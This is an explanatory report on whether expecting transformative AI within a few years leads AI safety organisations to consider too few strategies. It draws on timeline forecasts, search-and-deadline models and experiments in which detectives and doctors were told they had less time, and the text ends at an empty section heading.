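# Does belief in short AI timelines narrow strategic thinking in AI safety?

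## What short timelines are, and what it would mean for them to narrow thinking

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, especially one in which humans lose control of them. Many people in the field believe that AI will transform the world within a few years. This belief should affect what they work on, since a ten-year project would finish too late to prepare for something expected in three. But psychologists have found that people who feel short of time often come up with fewer possibilities than people who feel they have plenty of time. If expecting AI to transform the world soon has the same effect, AI safety organisations may be overlooking strategies that would be worth pursuing even in the little time they think is left.

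### Timelines as distributions

A person's *AI timelines* are their beliefs about when *transformative AI*, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, will arrive. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (spring 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord offers some markers: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress.

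People usually state their timelines as a single year, which Ord argues leaves out most of what they believe. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI early, who publishes a full probability distribution for when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". When Ord wrote, the most likely year in that distribution was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then, because the distribution has a long right tail. His median was 2030, meaning he thought such AI was as likely as not to arrive by that year. The middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

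The gap between mode and median has caused public confusion. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Many readers took this as a prediction that it would arrive that year. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

Ord's own distribution is broader. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He and Kokotajlo are forecasting different milestones, so not all of the eight-year gap between their medians reflects disagreement.

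In this report, *short timelines* are beliefs that put much of the probability of transformative AI arriving within about five years. Kokotajlo's spring distribution qualifies, but Ord's does not, because he gives transformative AI only about a one in five chance of arriving in that time. The usage has changed, which matters when reading older strategy documents. Ord notes, crediting the policy researcher Helen Toner, that "short" meant ten to twenty years before ChatGPT.

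### Where forecasts stood in autumn 2026

Over 2026 the best-known short forecasts got shorter. Kokotajlo works with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that revises its estimates every few months. Its lowest milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at November 2027. Halstead and Lifland, who work with Kokotajlo and share a model with him, had medians of January 2029 and January 2030. Kokotajlo and Lifland differed far more in their 90th percentiles, which were April 2030 and October 2070.

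The largest move came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and it had unusual access to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot follow all of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

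Five days later, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that METR's estimates implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's model, their most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

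That last milestone is essentially the one in Kokotajlo's spring distribution, which put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 27%. In November the range was 35–65% before the start of 2028. The comparison is rough because the November figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and the group conceded in the August update that its earlier forecasts had been unclear about whether they assumed this.

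Not everyone's timelines moved as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, is more skeptical. He argues that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research, and that people with long timelines never based their case on doubts that AI research could be automated. They expect progress to stall after AI excels at AI research but before it excels at everything, because there won't be enough data from other domains. He also suspects that Anthropic's researchers sped up partly because they had more computing power for experiments, in which case AI caused less of the speedup.

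Some experts still have much longer timelines. In April and May 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected artificial general intelligence by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. All three figures assume that it arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The survey set a high bar, requiring AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel to agree that it did.

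There is some reason to think the panel's date is too late. Its experts expected AI to manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it and that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had underestimated it even more. But being wrong about the next 18 months is weak evidence about 2050, and a careful person could still hold almost any of these views. The question about narrowing does not depend on who is right, because it is about how a belief affects the people who hold it.

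People often plan around a date earlier than the technology's expected arrival. A *perceived deadline* is the date by which people believe they must have acted. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until AI has some capability from the time until the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Two people with the same forecast for the technology may therefore perceive very different deadlines.

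### Pruning and narrowing

People make a strategy in three steps. They think up possible courses of action (*option generation*), judge how good each one is, and choose some to pursue. The *option set* is everything they consider. Short timelines ought to affect how people judge and choose options. The worry is that they also affect option generation, or cause people to skip judging the options.

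Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives examples of how priorities ought to change with timelines. Outreach to school and university students looks much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. So does building up an AI safety community in China, or backing candidates for junior political office, who need years to reach senior office. But detailed plans that use today's techniques become more valuable as timelines shorten.

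*Justified pruning* is dropping an option after considering it, because it would produce results too late. *Unjustified narrowing* is failing to think of an option, or dropping it without examining it, when it would have been worth considering given one's own timelines. If an organisation prunes the wrong options because its timelines turn out to be wrong, its mistake is in the forecast and doesn't count as unjustified narrowing.

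Suppose an invented organisation lists ten options. It believes there is a 10% chance of transformative AI within one year, 60% within five and 75% within eight, and it assumes that work finished after that date is worth nothing. It keeps six options, the weakest of which has an expected value of 1 point, and it drops these four:

- Outreach to school pupils would be worth 3 points but takes eight years. There is a 25% chance that it pays off in time, so its expected value is 0.75.
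- Backing candidates for state office would be worth 2 points and also takes eight years, which leaves 0.5.
- A book would be worth 2 points and takes five years. Its chance of being in time is 40%, which leaves 0.8.
- Building an AI safety community in China goes off the list when somebody says "there's no time for that" and the meeting moves on.

The first three cases are justified pruning. The fourth is unjustified narrowing if part of the idea was feasible. Regular contact between a few Chinese and Western safety researchers might take one year to set up and be worth 1.5 points. With a 90% chance of being in time, its expected value would be 1.35 points, more than that of the weakest option the organisation kept. Rejecting the whole project would have held up under examination, but nobody examined it, so the organisation missed the part worth keeping.

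There may also be an eleventh option that nobody thought of, such as persuading insurers to demand safety evidence from AI companies. If it was worth considering, its absence is also unjustified narrowing. This kind is much harder to detect, because the minutes of the meeting would list ten options at the start and six at the end whether or not an eleventh existed.

An outsider cannot tell from the final choice whether thinking has narrowed, as the book example shows. Ord also estimates that a book takes about five years to have an impact, but on his timelines it has an 80% chance of being in time. The same 2-point book is then worth 1.6 points, so he should keep it. He and the invented organisation reach opposite decisions without either having narrowed their thinking.

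A subtler error falls between the two definitions. The organisation might round its distribution to "about four years" and treat every five-year project as worthless. This does no harm with the 2-point book, but it would rule out a 3-point book, which would be worth 1.2 and deserve a place. The organisation would have considered the book, but judged it against a date that doesn't match its own beliefs. It could avoid this error by using the whole distribution, but not by brainstorming more options.

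An organisation may also reasonably prune scenarios in which it has little *leverage*, meaning how much good a given effort does if transformative AI arrives at a given time. Forethought estimates that if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more on average when AI research is automated by 2035 than when this happens by 2027. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start work immediately could achieve at least that larger reduction, but thinks funders probably do more good on the longer timeline. A research group and a foundation with identical timelines could therefore both have good reason to prune quite different scenarios.

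### People, organisations and the field

The claim that AI safety strategy is too narrow could be about individuals, organisations or the field as a whole, and it can be true at one level but false at another. If ten organisations each consider three options, with no overlap, the field considers thirty. Each organisation would look narrow from outside, but they might just be dividing the work sensibly. If all ten instead consider the same eight options, the field considers only eight, even though each organisation could reasonably be called open-minded.

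The *portfolio*, the spread of work across an organisation or the field, can be narrow even when thinking is not, because people may consider many options and then all choose the same one. Ord, who argues for planning across many timelines, suspects that people already working on AI risk may be betting on AI arriving early rather than just hedging against it, though he is not sure because the full portfolio is hard to know.

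Events like METR's assessment make it especially important to consider narrowing across the whole field, because they could alarm most organisations in the same week. If one organisation becomes alarmed and stops exploring, others can cover what it misses, but they are less able to do so if most of them are alarmed too.

### What would have to be true

For short timelines to narrow strategy in the way the hypothesis supposes, three things must hold in sequence.

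First, a belief in short timelines must produce *time pressure*, the feeling that there is too little time. This differs from a *time limit*, the time a person really has for a task. Someone can expect transformative AI in 2028 and still have a free afternoon to think about strategy. The evidence on this link comes from testimony and surveys of people in the field, and it is limited so far. Tadepalli mentions people who posted about feeling "physically ill" after METR's assessment, but this is a sign of distress in a few people who chose to post, which is different from feeling rushed. A survey that recorded both timelines and felt pressure, before and after an event like that assessment, would be far more useful.

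Second, the pressure must lead people to generate fewer options. Experiments are the right way to test this, because experimenters can assign the pressure at random, which no survey of AI safety researchers can do. In one experiment, police officers only believed that they had less time. Models of search are also relevant. Thinking up options takes time, so a person with a closer deadline should sometimes search less, and a drop in the number of options is unjustified only if it is larger than the deadline justifies.

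Third, the loss must persist through months of planning by groups. This link is the hardest to test in the laboratory. A participant who misses an idea in a short experiment has no later chance to find it, but an organisation can return to the question the next week, hire someone with a different background, or hear the idea from a critic. Groups might also make the loss worse if colleagues under the same strain settle early on the same few ideas. Relevant evidence includes studies of real organisations under time pressure and the public record of what AI safety organisations did when forecasts shortened.

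The hypothesis in this form needs every link to hold. The first would fail if people whose timelines shortened felt no more rushed than before. The second would fail if they felt rushed but produced as many distinct options as comparable colleagues. The third would be in doubt if early gaps in the option set closed after a few rounds of planning. It would also count against the hypothesis if the only options to disappear were slow ones, each with a recorded reason, because that would suggest justified pruning. And if organisations with long timelines had equally short lists, the cause would more likely be something they all share, such as their funders or their training.

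Short timelines could even widen the range of options people consider, by making them take seriously proposals they would otherwise dismiss as too drastic. After their November revision, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause in frontier AI development followed by an international agreement. The proposal is bold, but it is poor evidence of widening because the group had already published plans in the summer for slowing AI down. To tell whether a shorter forecast adds or removes options, we would need to know which ones people were considering before the forecast changed.

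## Models of how much search a shorter deadline justifies

Claiming that an organisation considers too few options requires a rough idea of how many it should consider. Simple models can provide a rough estimate, but the exact numbers depend on assumptions that nobody can check for AI safety strategy.

### Discounting for lateness

The hypothetical organisation with ten options multiplied each option's value by its chance of paying off before transformative AI arrived. By the same rule, Ord's five-year book keeps 80% of its value. Ord writes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that he used to think there was no time for another book, but now thinks he overrated that argument.

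For someone with much shorter timelines, the same book might have only a 30% chance of being in time. Compare it with a quick project worth 1 point that pays off almost at once:

| Full value of the book | Expected value at 80% | Expected value at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

On either view, the quick project is a better choice than the weakest book and a worse choice than the strongest. The ranking changes only for books worth between 1.25 and 3.3 times as much as the quick project. In general, a slow option is the better choice only if its value multiplied by its chance of being in time is greater than the value of the quick option.

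How often that happens depends on how far apart the best options are. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. His example of a large payoff is Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate to charity. He credits it with thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. No plausible discount for a late payoff would cancel an advantage that large, but very few projects have one.

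The discount on longer projects also grows more gradually than a single forecast date suggests. Kokotajlo's spring forecast gave a 37% chance that AI matching top experts would arrive after January 2033, and a 24% chance that it would come after January 2037. On those numbers, a project lasting nearly seven years would keep 37% of its value, and one lasting nearly eleven would keep 24%. His group has since moved its forecasts earlier, so the current discount is steeper.

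Treating late work as worthless is probably too harsh, because a plan that matures after transformative AI could be badly disrupted, as Ord expects, and still have some value. If late work kept a fifth of its value, the book with a 30% chance of being in time would have an expected value of 44% of its full value, and would need to be 2.3 times as good as the quick project instead of 3.3. However, Ord notes that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours immediate work and sometimes matters more than the risk of being late.

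This discount re-ranks options that somebody has already thought of and assessed. Thinking of options and assessing them also takes time, and a closer deadline means that this work uses a larger share of the time left.

### How many options to examine

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. An organisation has *T* weeks before its deadline, and each option takes *c* weeks to think up and examine. An option's quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. After examining *n* options, the organisation carries out the best one, which produces value equal to its quality in each remaining week.

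The expected quality of the best of *n* such options is *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 0.5 for one option, 0.75 for three and 0.9 for nine. The organisation should therefore choose *n* to maximise

(*T* − *nc*) × *n*/(*n* + 1).

Each extra option uses up *c* weeks and raises the expected quality by less than the one before. Setting the derivative to zero gives *T* = *c*(*n*² + 2*n*), so the best number is

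*n* = √(1 + *T*/*c*) − 1.

If each option takes one week, the results, rounded to whole options, are:

| Deadline | Options worth examining | Loss from stopping at three | Loss from stopping at two | Loss from stopping at one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (520 weeks) | 22 | 19% | 28% | 46% |
| 5 years (260 weeks) | 15 | 16% | 25% | 44% |
| 2 years (104 weeks) | 9 | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| 1 year (52 weeks) | 6 | 7% | 15% | 35% |
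| 6 months (26 weeks) | 4 | 2% | 9% | 29% |

Cutting the deadline from ten years to two therefore justifies examining 9 options instead of 22. The organisation would spend fewer weeks searching but a larger share of its time, about 9% instead of 4%. Small errors in the number of options hardly matter. With two years left, examining five options instead of nine loses less than 4%. Examining all 22 would lose about 8%, somewhat less than examining only three.

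The number of options worth examining depends only on the ratio of *T* to *c*. If a first look takes one working day instead of a week, two years again justifies examining about 22 options. An organisation could reasonably list many ideas, spend a day on each, and study only a few of them properly.

When the date of transformative AI is uncertain, *T* can be the average time left, as long as the search would end before the earliest plausible date. Someone who thinks one year and ten years are equally likely has an average of 286 weeks left and should examine 16 options, compared with six if they planned only for the one-year case. The long scenario has more weight in the average because a good strategy would be useful for more weeks. Someone who thinks they have more leverage in the short scenario should choose a number closer to six.

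The answer changes a lot if a few options are far better than the rest. Suppose the value of options follows a Pareto distribution, with one in four at least twice as good as the minimum and one in a hundred at least ten times as good. A result in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) implies that the expected best of *n* options then grows roughly with the square root of *n*. The organisation should spend about a third of its time searching, which means examining 35 options if it has two years. If it stopped at three, it would lose more than half the achievable value. A shorter deadline justifies a steeper cut in search here, because the best number of options to examine falls in proportion to the time left, but that number starts at about 173 with ten years left.

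Correlation between options, by contrast, lowers the number worth examining. If half of each option's quality comes from something that all the options share, such as whether governments will listen to anyone, the best number with a two-year deadline falls from nine to seven, and stopping at three loses only 5%. Options can also resemble each other in pairs or groups. Nine versions of the same lobbying campaign are much closer to one option than to nine, so the count should include only distinct options.

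The formula also fixes the number of options in advance, which a sensible organisation would not do. Economists call the more flexible version Pandora's problem. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) explains that the economist Martin Weitzman solved the basic case in 1979 with a rule that sets the order of inspection beforehand but lets the searcher stop when the results are good enough. In the illustration with two years left, the organisation should stop once it finds an option better than about 0.87. It would then examine about seven options on average instead of nine, and about a quarter of the time it would stop after only one or two. With ten years left, it should hold out for 0.94.

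A very short list can therefore result from a lucky early find. But the rule requires the organisation to recognise when an option is close to the best possible, and in strategy nobody knows how good the best possible option is. An organisation that stops at its first idea because it seems excellent is justified only if the idea is as good as it seems.

Options can also expire during the search, as when a promising job candidate accepts another offer or a political opening closes, and this can justify committing sooner. Hiring more people to search weakens the case for committing early. *Sequential Search with Planning* (2026) describes a model by Lee and Li in which the searcher chooses how intensively to search before a deadline. An organisation can similarly have three people examine three options in the same week, which saves calendar time but takes them away from other work.

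### Published models of breadth and depth

The illustration assumes that a week is enough to learn exactly how good an option is. In more realistic models, the searcher can choose between looking briefly at many options and closely at a few. *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma* (Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2020) describes a searcher who has a fixed number of tests to divide among options whose chances of success are unknown. She must assign all the tests before seeing any results, and then picks the option that looks best.

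Someone with about five tests or fewer should use each on a different option. With more tests, the best number of options to examine grows roughly with the square root of the number of tests. Someone with 100 tests should test ten options ten times each instead of testing 100 options once each. She should examine more options less thoroughly when good ones are rare. She should also start with more options if she can use early results to choose which to test further.

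This square root resembles the one in the illustration but has a different cause. Here extra time goes into testing options more thoroughly, whereas in the illustration most of it goes into carrying out the chosen option. Two different trade-offs give similar answers, which is some reason to trust the general pattern that the number of options falls more slowly than the time available, although the Pareto case is an exception.

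*Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models* (Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2022) finds that even a searcher with almost no time should examine several options. In its model, she can divide her time as finely as she likes, and longer looks give more reliable information. When her total time is very short compared with what she would need to tell the options apart, the best number to examine is five, whatever the distribution of quality. Examining only one is worst, because it leaves her nothing to choose between. The model assumes that the options look identical beforehand. A searcher who already has good reason to prefer some of them should examine fewer.

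*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) makes the best case for examining one option, or none. It models someone who makes a long series of quick decisions and imagines possible outcomes before each one. Thinking for longer improves the current decision but leaves time for fewer later ones. Imagining a single outcome is best if acting takes less than ten times as long as imagining an outcome, and a mistake loses as much as a success gains.

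An AI safety organisation choosing a strategy is in nearly the opposite position. If it can assess an option in a week and then spends two years carrying out its choice, carrying out the choice takes about a hundred times as long as assessing an option. It also has few other strategic decisions to spend the saved time on, so the argument for deciding after one quick thought applies much better to answering email than to setting a research agenda.

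People do not follow these models exactly, even when nobody rushes them. In *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions* (Vidal, Soto-Faraco and colleagues, 2022), participants spent between 2 and 32 coins on testing fruit suppliers and then bought 100 apricots from one supplier. When good fruit was rare, the number of suppliers they tested rose with their budget to the power of about 0.80, while the optimal power was 0.88, so they tested too few suppliers in the setting where breadth was most valuable. When good fruit was common, they tended to test slightly too many. If good AI safety strategies are rare, organisations might consider too few of them for reasons unrelated to timelines.

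### Working on the first idea or looking for another

All the models so far separate searching from acting, or at least put the search first. In practice, an organisation usually already has an idea and must decide when to stop working on it and look for alternatives. Carnehl and Schneider (2022) model this choice in *On Risk and Time Pressure*. Their main example is an entrepreneur who must reach a milestone before her funding runs out.

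At every moment she divides her effort between *doing* (working on her first idea) and *thinking* (looking for an alternative). The first idea may be fundamentally flawed, in which case working on it will never produce a solution. If it is sound, a solution arrives at random at a known average rate, so the longer she works on it without success, the less she believes in it. Thinking also succeeds at random at a known rate, but once she finds an alternative she still has to carry it out, so an alternative is worth less as the deadline approaches and nothing once it arrives. She would rather exert less effort, so she would like to finish early.

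Carnehl and Schneider first remove parts of the problem to see what each one does. Without a deadline, an agent who is confident enough in her first idea starts with it, loses faith in it if it fails, and then looks for an alternative until she finds one. If there is a deadline, effort has no cost, and alternatives are as valuable as the first idea when there is plenty of time, she may instead look for an alternative early, while there is time to use it, and turn to the first idea when there no longer is.

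Combining the two leaves three possible plans. She may work on the first idea throughout, or look for alternatives and then switch to the first idea. If she is optimistic and the deadline is distant, she may start with the first idea, leave it to look for alternatives, and return to it near the end.

She delays exploring because the first idea might work quickly and save her the effort of finding and developing another. But Carnehl and Schneider prove that, when an alternative succeeds at a known rate once found, she would be more likely to succeed if she left all her work on the first idea until the end. They use this to explain the "false starts" that business researchers observe in young companies. The founder of Triangulate, for instance, later blamed its failure partly on rushing to launch its platform instead of researching what customers wanted.

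She returns to the first idea, although she has already tried it and now believes in it less, because it might still produce a solution directly. An alternative found in the last weeks would come too late to carry out. Carnehl and Schneider call this final stretch a "Hail Mary", after the desperate long pass in American football. An organisation that drops its search near a deadline and goes back to an old plan may therefore be acting sensibly.

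The model also helps estimate when that point arrives. In a numerical example, Carnehl and Schneider give the first idea a 75% chance of being sound. If one unit of time is a year, a sound first idea succeeds after 16 months on average, finding an alternative takes a year, and carrying it out takes another year. Success is worth ten years of running costs. Their formulas then imply that an agent with less than about 14 months left should put everything into her first idea. With between 14 months and about 4.7 years, she should look for an alternative first. With more time than that, she should begin with the first idea, but for about six months at most.

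With a two-year deadline, exploring for about the first ten months raises her chance of success from 58% to 64%. With four years, exploring first raises it from 71% to 91%. The shorter deadline greatly reduces the benefit of exploring, but exploring is still worthwhile with two years.

A shorter deadline can make an agent explore sooner. Carnehl and Schneider show that shortening the deadline either shortens or leaves unchanged both the initial period of work on the first idea and the period of exploration that follows. An agent whose deadline moves from ten years to four may drop her first idea and look for alternatives immediately, but spend less time looking.

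High confidence in the first idea can do more damage than the deadline. Someone who is confident enough in that idea never starts by exploring, whatever the deadline, and greater initial confidence can lower their overall chance of success. An organisation that pursues one plan from the start might therefore have short timelines, or it might be very sure of its plan.

The model assumes that the deadline is a known date, which fits AI badly. Carnehl and Schneider say that their three plans remain the only possible ones when the deadline is random, provided that the chance of it arriving soon keeps rising until it arrives. In Kokotajlo's spring distribution, that chance rises only for a while. If AI has not matched top experts before the next US presidential term, the distribution implies a 49% chance that it will during that term. If it still has not, the chance for the following term is only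 35%. An organisation that reached 2033 without transformative AI might therefore have good reason to start exploring again, which the model's agent never does.

The model also assumes that failure is evidence against only the first idea. If the problem itself is too hard, failure should lower her hopes for the alternatives too. Carnehl and Schneider give a condition under which the same three plans still cover every case, but this kind of correlation makes looking for alternatives less attractive.

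### What would justify a set of one or two

In the illustration, examining two options is best only when the deadline is between five and eleven times as long as it takes to examine one. If each option takes a week, the deadline would have to be five to eleven weeks away. For two to be the best number with two years left, each option would have to take more than nine weeks to examine, and with five years left, nearly six months. Some options take that long to assess properly, but almost all can be considered briefly in less time.

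An organisation that shortens its planning horizon from ten years to two could therefore defend halving the list of strategies it considers. It could perhaps defend cutting the list by four fifths if the list was very long and a few strategies are much better than the rest. Believing that transformative AI is two to five years away would rarely be enough to justify considering only one or two strategies. That would need a further reason, such as finding an exceptional strategy early or having to decide within weeks.

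## Experiments in which people only believed they had less time

If an experimenter halves the time for a task, people may produce fewer ideas simply because they have to stop sooner. Some experimenters have avoided this problem by giving all participants the same amount of time and telling only some that it is short. Their results are the closest laboratory evidence on the narrowing hypothesis, because expecting transformative AI soon does not shorten anyone's working week either.

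### Detectives who expected less time

In *The effects of subjective time pressure and individual differences on hypotheses generation*, Alison, Doran and colleagues (2013) had 76 police officers work through a computer simulation of a rape investigation. The officers came up with hypotheses about what had happened and decided what to do first. The researchers told 35 of them that they would "get less time to complete the scenario compared with other officers". The other 41 were controls, but both groups had the same amount of time.

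The officers who expected less time generated fewer hypotheses. The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups were small. In a simple comparison of 35 people with 41, a difference usually has to be at least 0.46 standard deviations to count as statistically significant, so small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it.

Kim, Alison and Christiansen (2020), in *The impact of individual differences on investigative hypothesis generation under time pressure*, used much the same design with 133 Korean detectives. They told 66 detectives that they would have to complete the task under time pressure and gave the other 67 no such instruction. Both groups again had the same amount of time. This time the researchers also scored the quality of the hypotheses, using criteria from expert detectives.

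The pressured detectives produced fewer hypotheses, and worse ones. The drop in quality matters because a shorter list does little harm if only the weak ideas are missing. If the detectives had merely skipped their weakest ideas, the rest should have been better on average. (This reasoning assumes that the score measured average quality. A score that added up points for each idea would fall whenever the list got shorter.)

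The second study makes the first more believable, since it was larger and took place in another country. It is not fully independent, because Alison worked on both. In both studies, participants who were told they were under time pressure may also have rushed because they guessed the experimenter expected it.

Choosing a strategy also differs from explaining a crime because several strategies can be good, while only one account of a crime is true. Detectives can draw on evidence and past cases, whereas some of the best strategies may be ones nobody has tried. Pressure might harm the invention of new strategies either more or less than it harms the recall of familiar explanations.

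### Doctors who thought they were behind schedule

Doctors do something similar to detectives when they list possible diagnoses. Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 75 senior internal medicine residents to diagnose eight written cases with or without time pressure (*Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure*). In *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, the same research group writes that its procedure led residents to believe they were under ever-increasing pressure to finish.

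The pressured residents thought of fewer plausible diagnoses. The standardised effect was −0.32, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation if the groups were of equal size. They also felt more stress and got more diagnoses wrong. Alqahtani and colleagues conclude that pressure made the residents less accurate by raising their stress and shortening their lists of diagnoses. The evidence that pressure caused the stress and the shorter lists is solid, because the researchers assigned the pressure at random. There is weaker evidence that these effects led to the errors. The researchers did not assign the length of the lists, so careless reading, for example, could have caused both the short lists and the wrong answers.

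The lists may have got shorter because people who feel pressed stop looking before their time runs out, as an earlier experiment by the same group suggests. In *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?* (Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues, 2016), residents who were told after each case that they were behind schedule worked faster and were less accurate than the controls.

If people produce fewer options mainly because they stop early, an organisation could recover much of the loss by setting the length of a strategy session in advance and keeping everyone until the end. This would help less if pressure also makes each hour of thinking less productive.

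The evidence from doctors is mixed. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, emergency physicians under time pressure spent significantly less time listing possible diagnoses, but time pressure was not statistically significantly linked to whether they listed the expected diagnosis (p = 0.09). The study included only about 40 doctors, so this result is weak evidence. It also concerns a single diagnosis, so doctors could have left out other plausible ones without affecting the result.

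*Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* reports on time pressure that no experimenter imposed. Residents mentioned an average of 3.18 possible diagnoses in cases where they felt short of time and 3.25 in cases where they did not. They felt short of time in only 11 of the 55 cases, so the true difference could easily be as large as one diagnosis in either direction.

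There is fairly good evidence that believing they have less time can lead people to list fewer explanations. Two experiments with detectives and one with doctors found this effect, and the studies that did not find it were too small to contradict them.

### Who resisted the pressure

Alison and colleagues also looked at whether officers' experience, fluid ability (skill at reasoning about unfamiliar problems) and time urgency (a habitual sense of being in a hurry) affected how well they coped. Officers with low time urgency, who tend to feel that time passes more slowly than it does, kept generating hypotheses despite the pressure.

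Kim and colleagues found the same for both the number and the quality of hypotheses. They also found that pressure had less effect on the number of hypotheses from detectives with a low need for closure, who are comfortable without a definite answer.

The agreement on time urgency is important because both studies ran several tests, and a trait that matters in both is less likely to be a fluke than one that matters in only one. Alison's team tested three traits against two outcomes, which makes six tests. If none of the traits mattered and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant would still be about one in four. For Kim's team, which tested four traits against two outcomes, it would be about one in three.

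Pressure also made the British team's officers more likely to prioritise their actions at the start of the investigation, but only if they had low time urgency or high fluid ability. So the officers with low time urgency kept thinking of explanations while becoming choosier about what to do first. An organisation with short timelines should want to do roughly the same, thinking of as many options as it has time for and then choosing strictly among them. But only some of the 35 pressured officers had low time urgency, so the finding is little more than a hint that people can do both.

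Alison's team found that experience made no difference to the effect of time pressure, but Kim's team found that pressure lowered the quality of the most experienced detectives' hypotheses the least.

The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues found that experience protected the quality of hypotheses, whereas the earlier study counted them. Under pressure, experienced detectives might list as few hypotheses as everyone else, but better ones. The earlier study was also small for testing the role of experience, since it takes many more people to show that an effect differs between groups than to show that it exists. Its failure to find a role for experience is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

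Alqahtani and colleagues suggested another possibility, that pressure harms accuracy only in doctors of intermediate expertise, and only on cases that are not too difficult. Beginners may do badly, and experts well, whether or not they are under pressure. Two studies could then reach opposite conclusions because one recruited more beginners than the other. Because the explanation came after the results, it needs its own test.

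Even if experience protects detectives, it may not protect AI safety strategists. A detective with twenty years of service has seen many similar cases and learned which explanations turned out to be right. Nobody has lived through the arrival of transformative AI, so a senior strategist has had much less chance to learn which strategies work.

### Whether the belief justified a shorter list

The officers who expected less time did not know that the message was false. The simple formula for how many options to examine before a deadline implies that a person who thinks she has half as much time should examine roughly a third fewer. So some of the drop in these experiments may have been a sensible response to the time participants thought they had.

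The experiments cannot show how much of the drop was a sensible response to expecting less time. An officer told only that she would get "less time" than others could have imagined losing a tenth of it or half of it, and these would justify different drops. The fall in quality that Kim's team found is harder to justify, but even that could follow from a reasonable decision to spend less time on each idea.

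This limits what the results can show about AI safety. They are evidence that beliefs about time change how many possibilities people generate, but not that generating fewer is unjustified.

To isolate the effect of feeling hurried, an experiment has to create that feeling without giving people any reason to think they have less time. *How much time to figure out how to get where?* (Plonski, Patel and colleagues, 2025) came close. Its 226 participants planned routes on maps of unfamiliar towns and traced them with a mouse, earning a small bonus for each route. On some maps, chosen at random, they saw the words "urgent, hurry up!!!" and a red timer counting up. On the others they saw "not urgent". The screen always showed a countdown of the time left for the whole task, so the urgent message gave them no new information about how much time they had.

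The researchers also varied the real time limit, giving some people 35 minutes and others 25. The urgent messages raised stress and shortened the time people spent planning before they began to trace, but the shorter real limit did not reduce planning time. The result is more trustworthy than most in this area because the researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

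However, people who planned less did not draw longer routes when the message was urgent. The extra planning time may not have helped much, or the task could hardly have shown its benefit. The researchers designed every map to have at least two routes of similar length, so a person who took the first route she saw would often have done about as well as one who compared several. Strategies for AI safety probably differ more in quality than these routes did in length.

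### Choosing the urgent task over the better one

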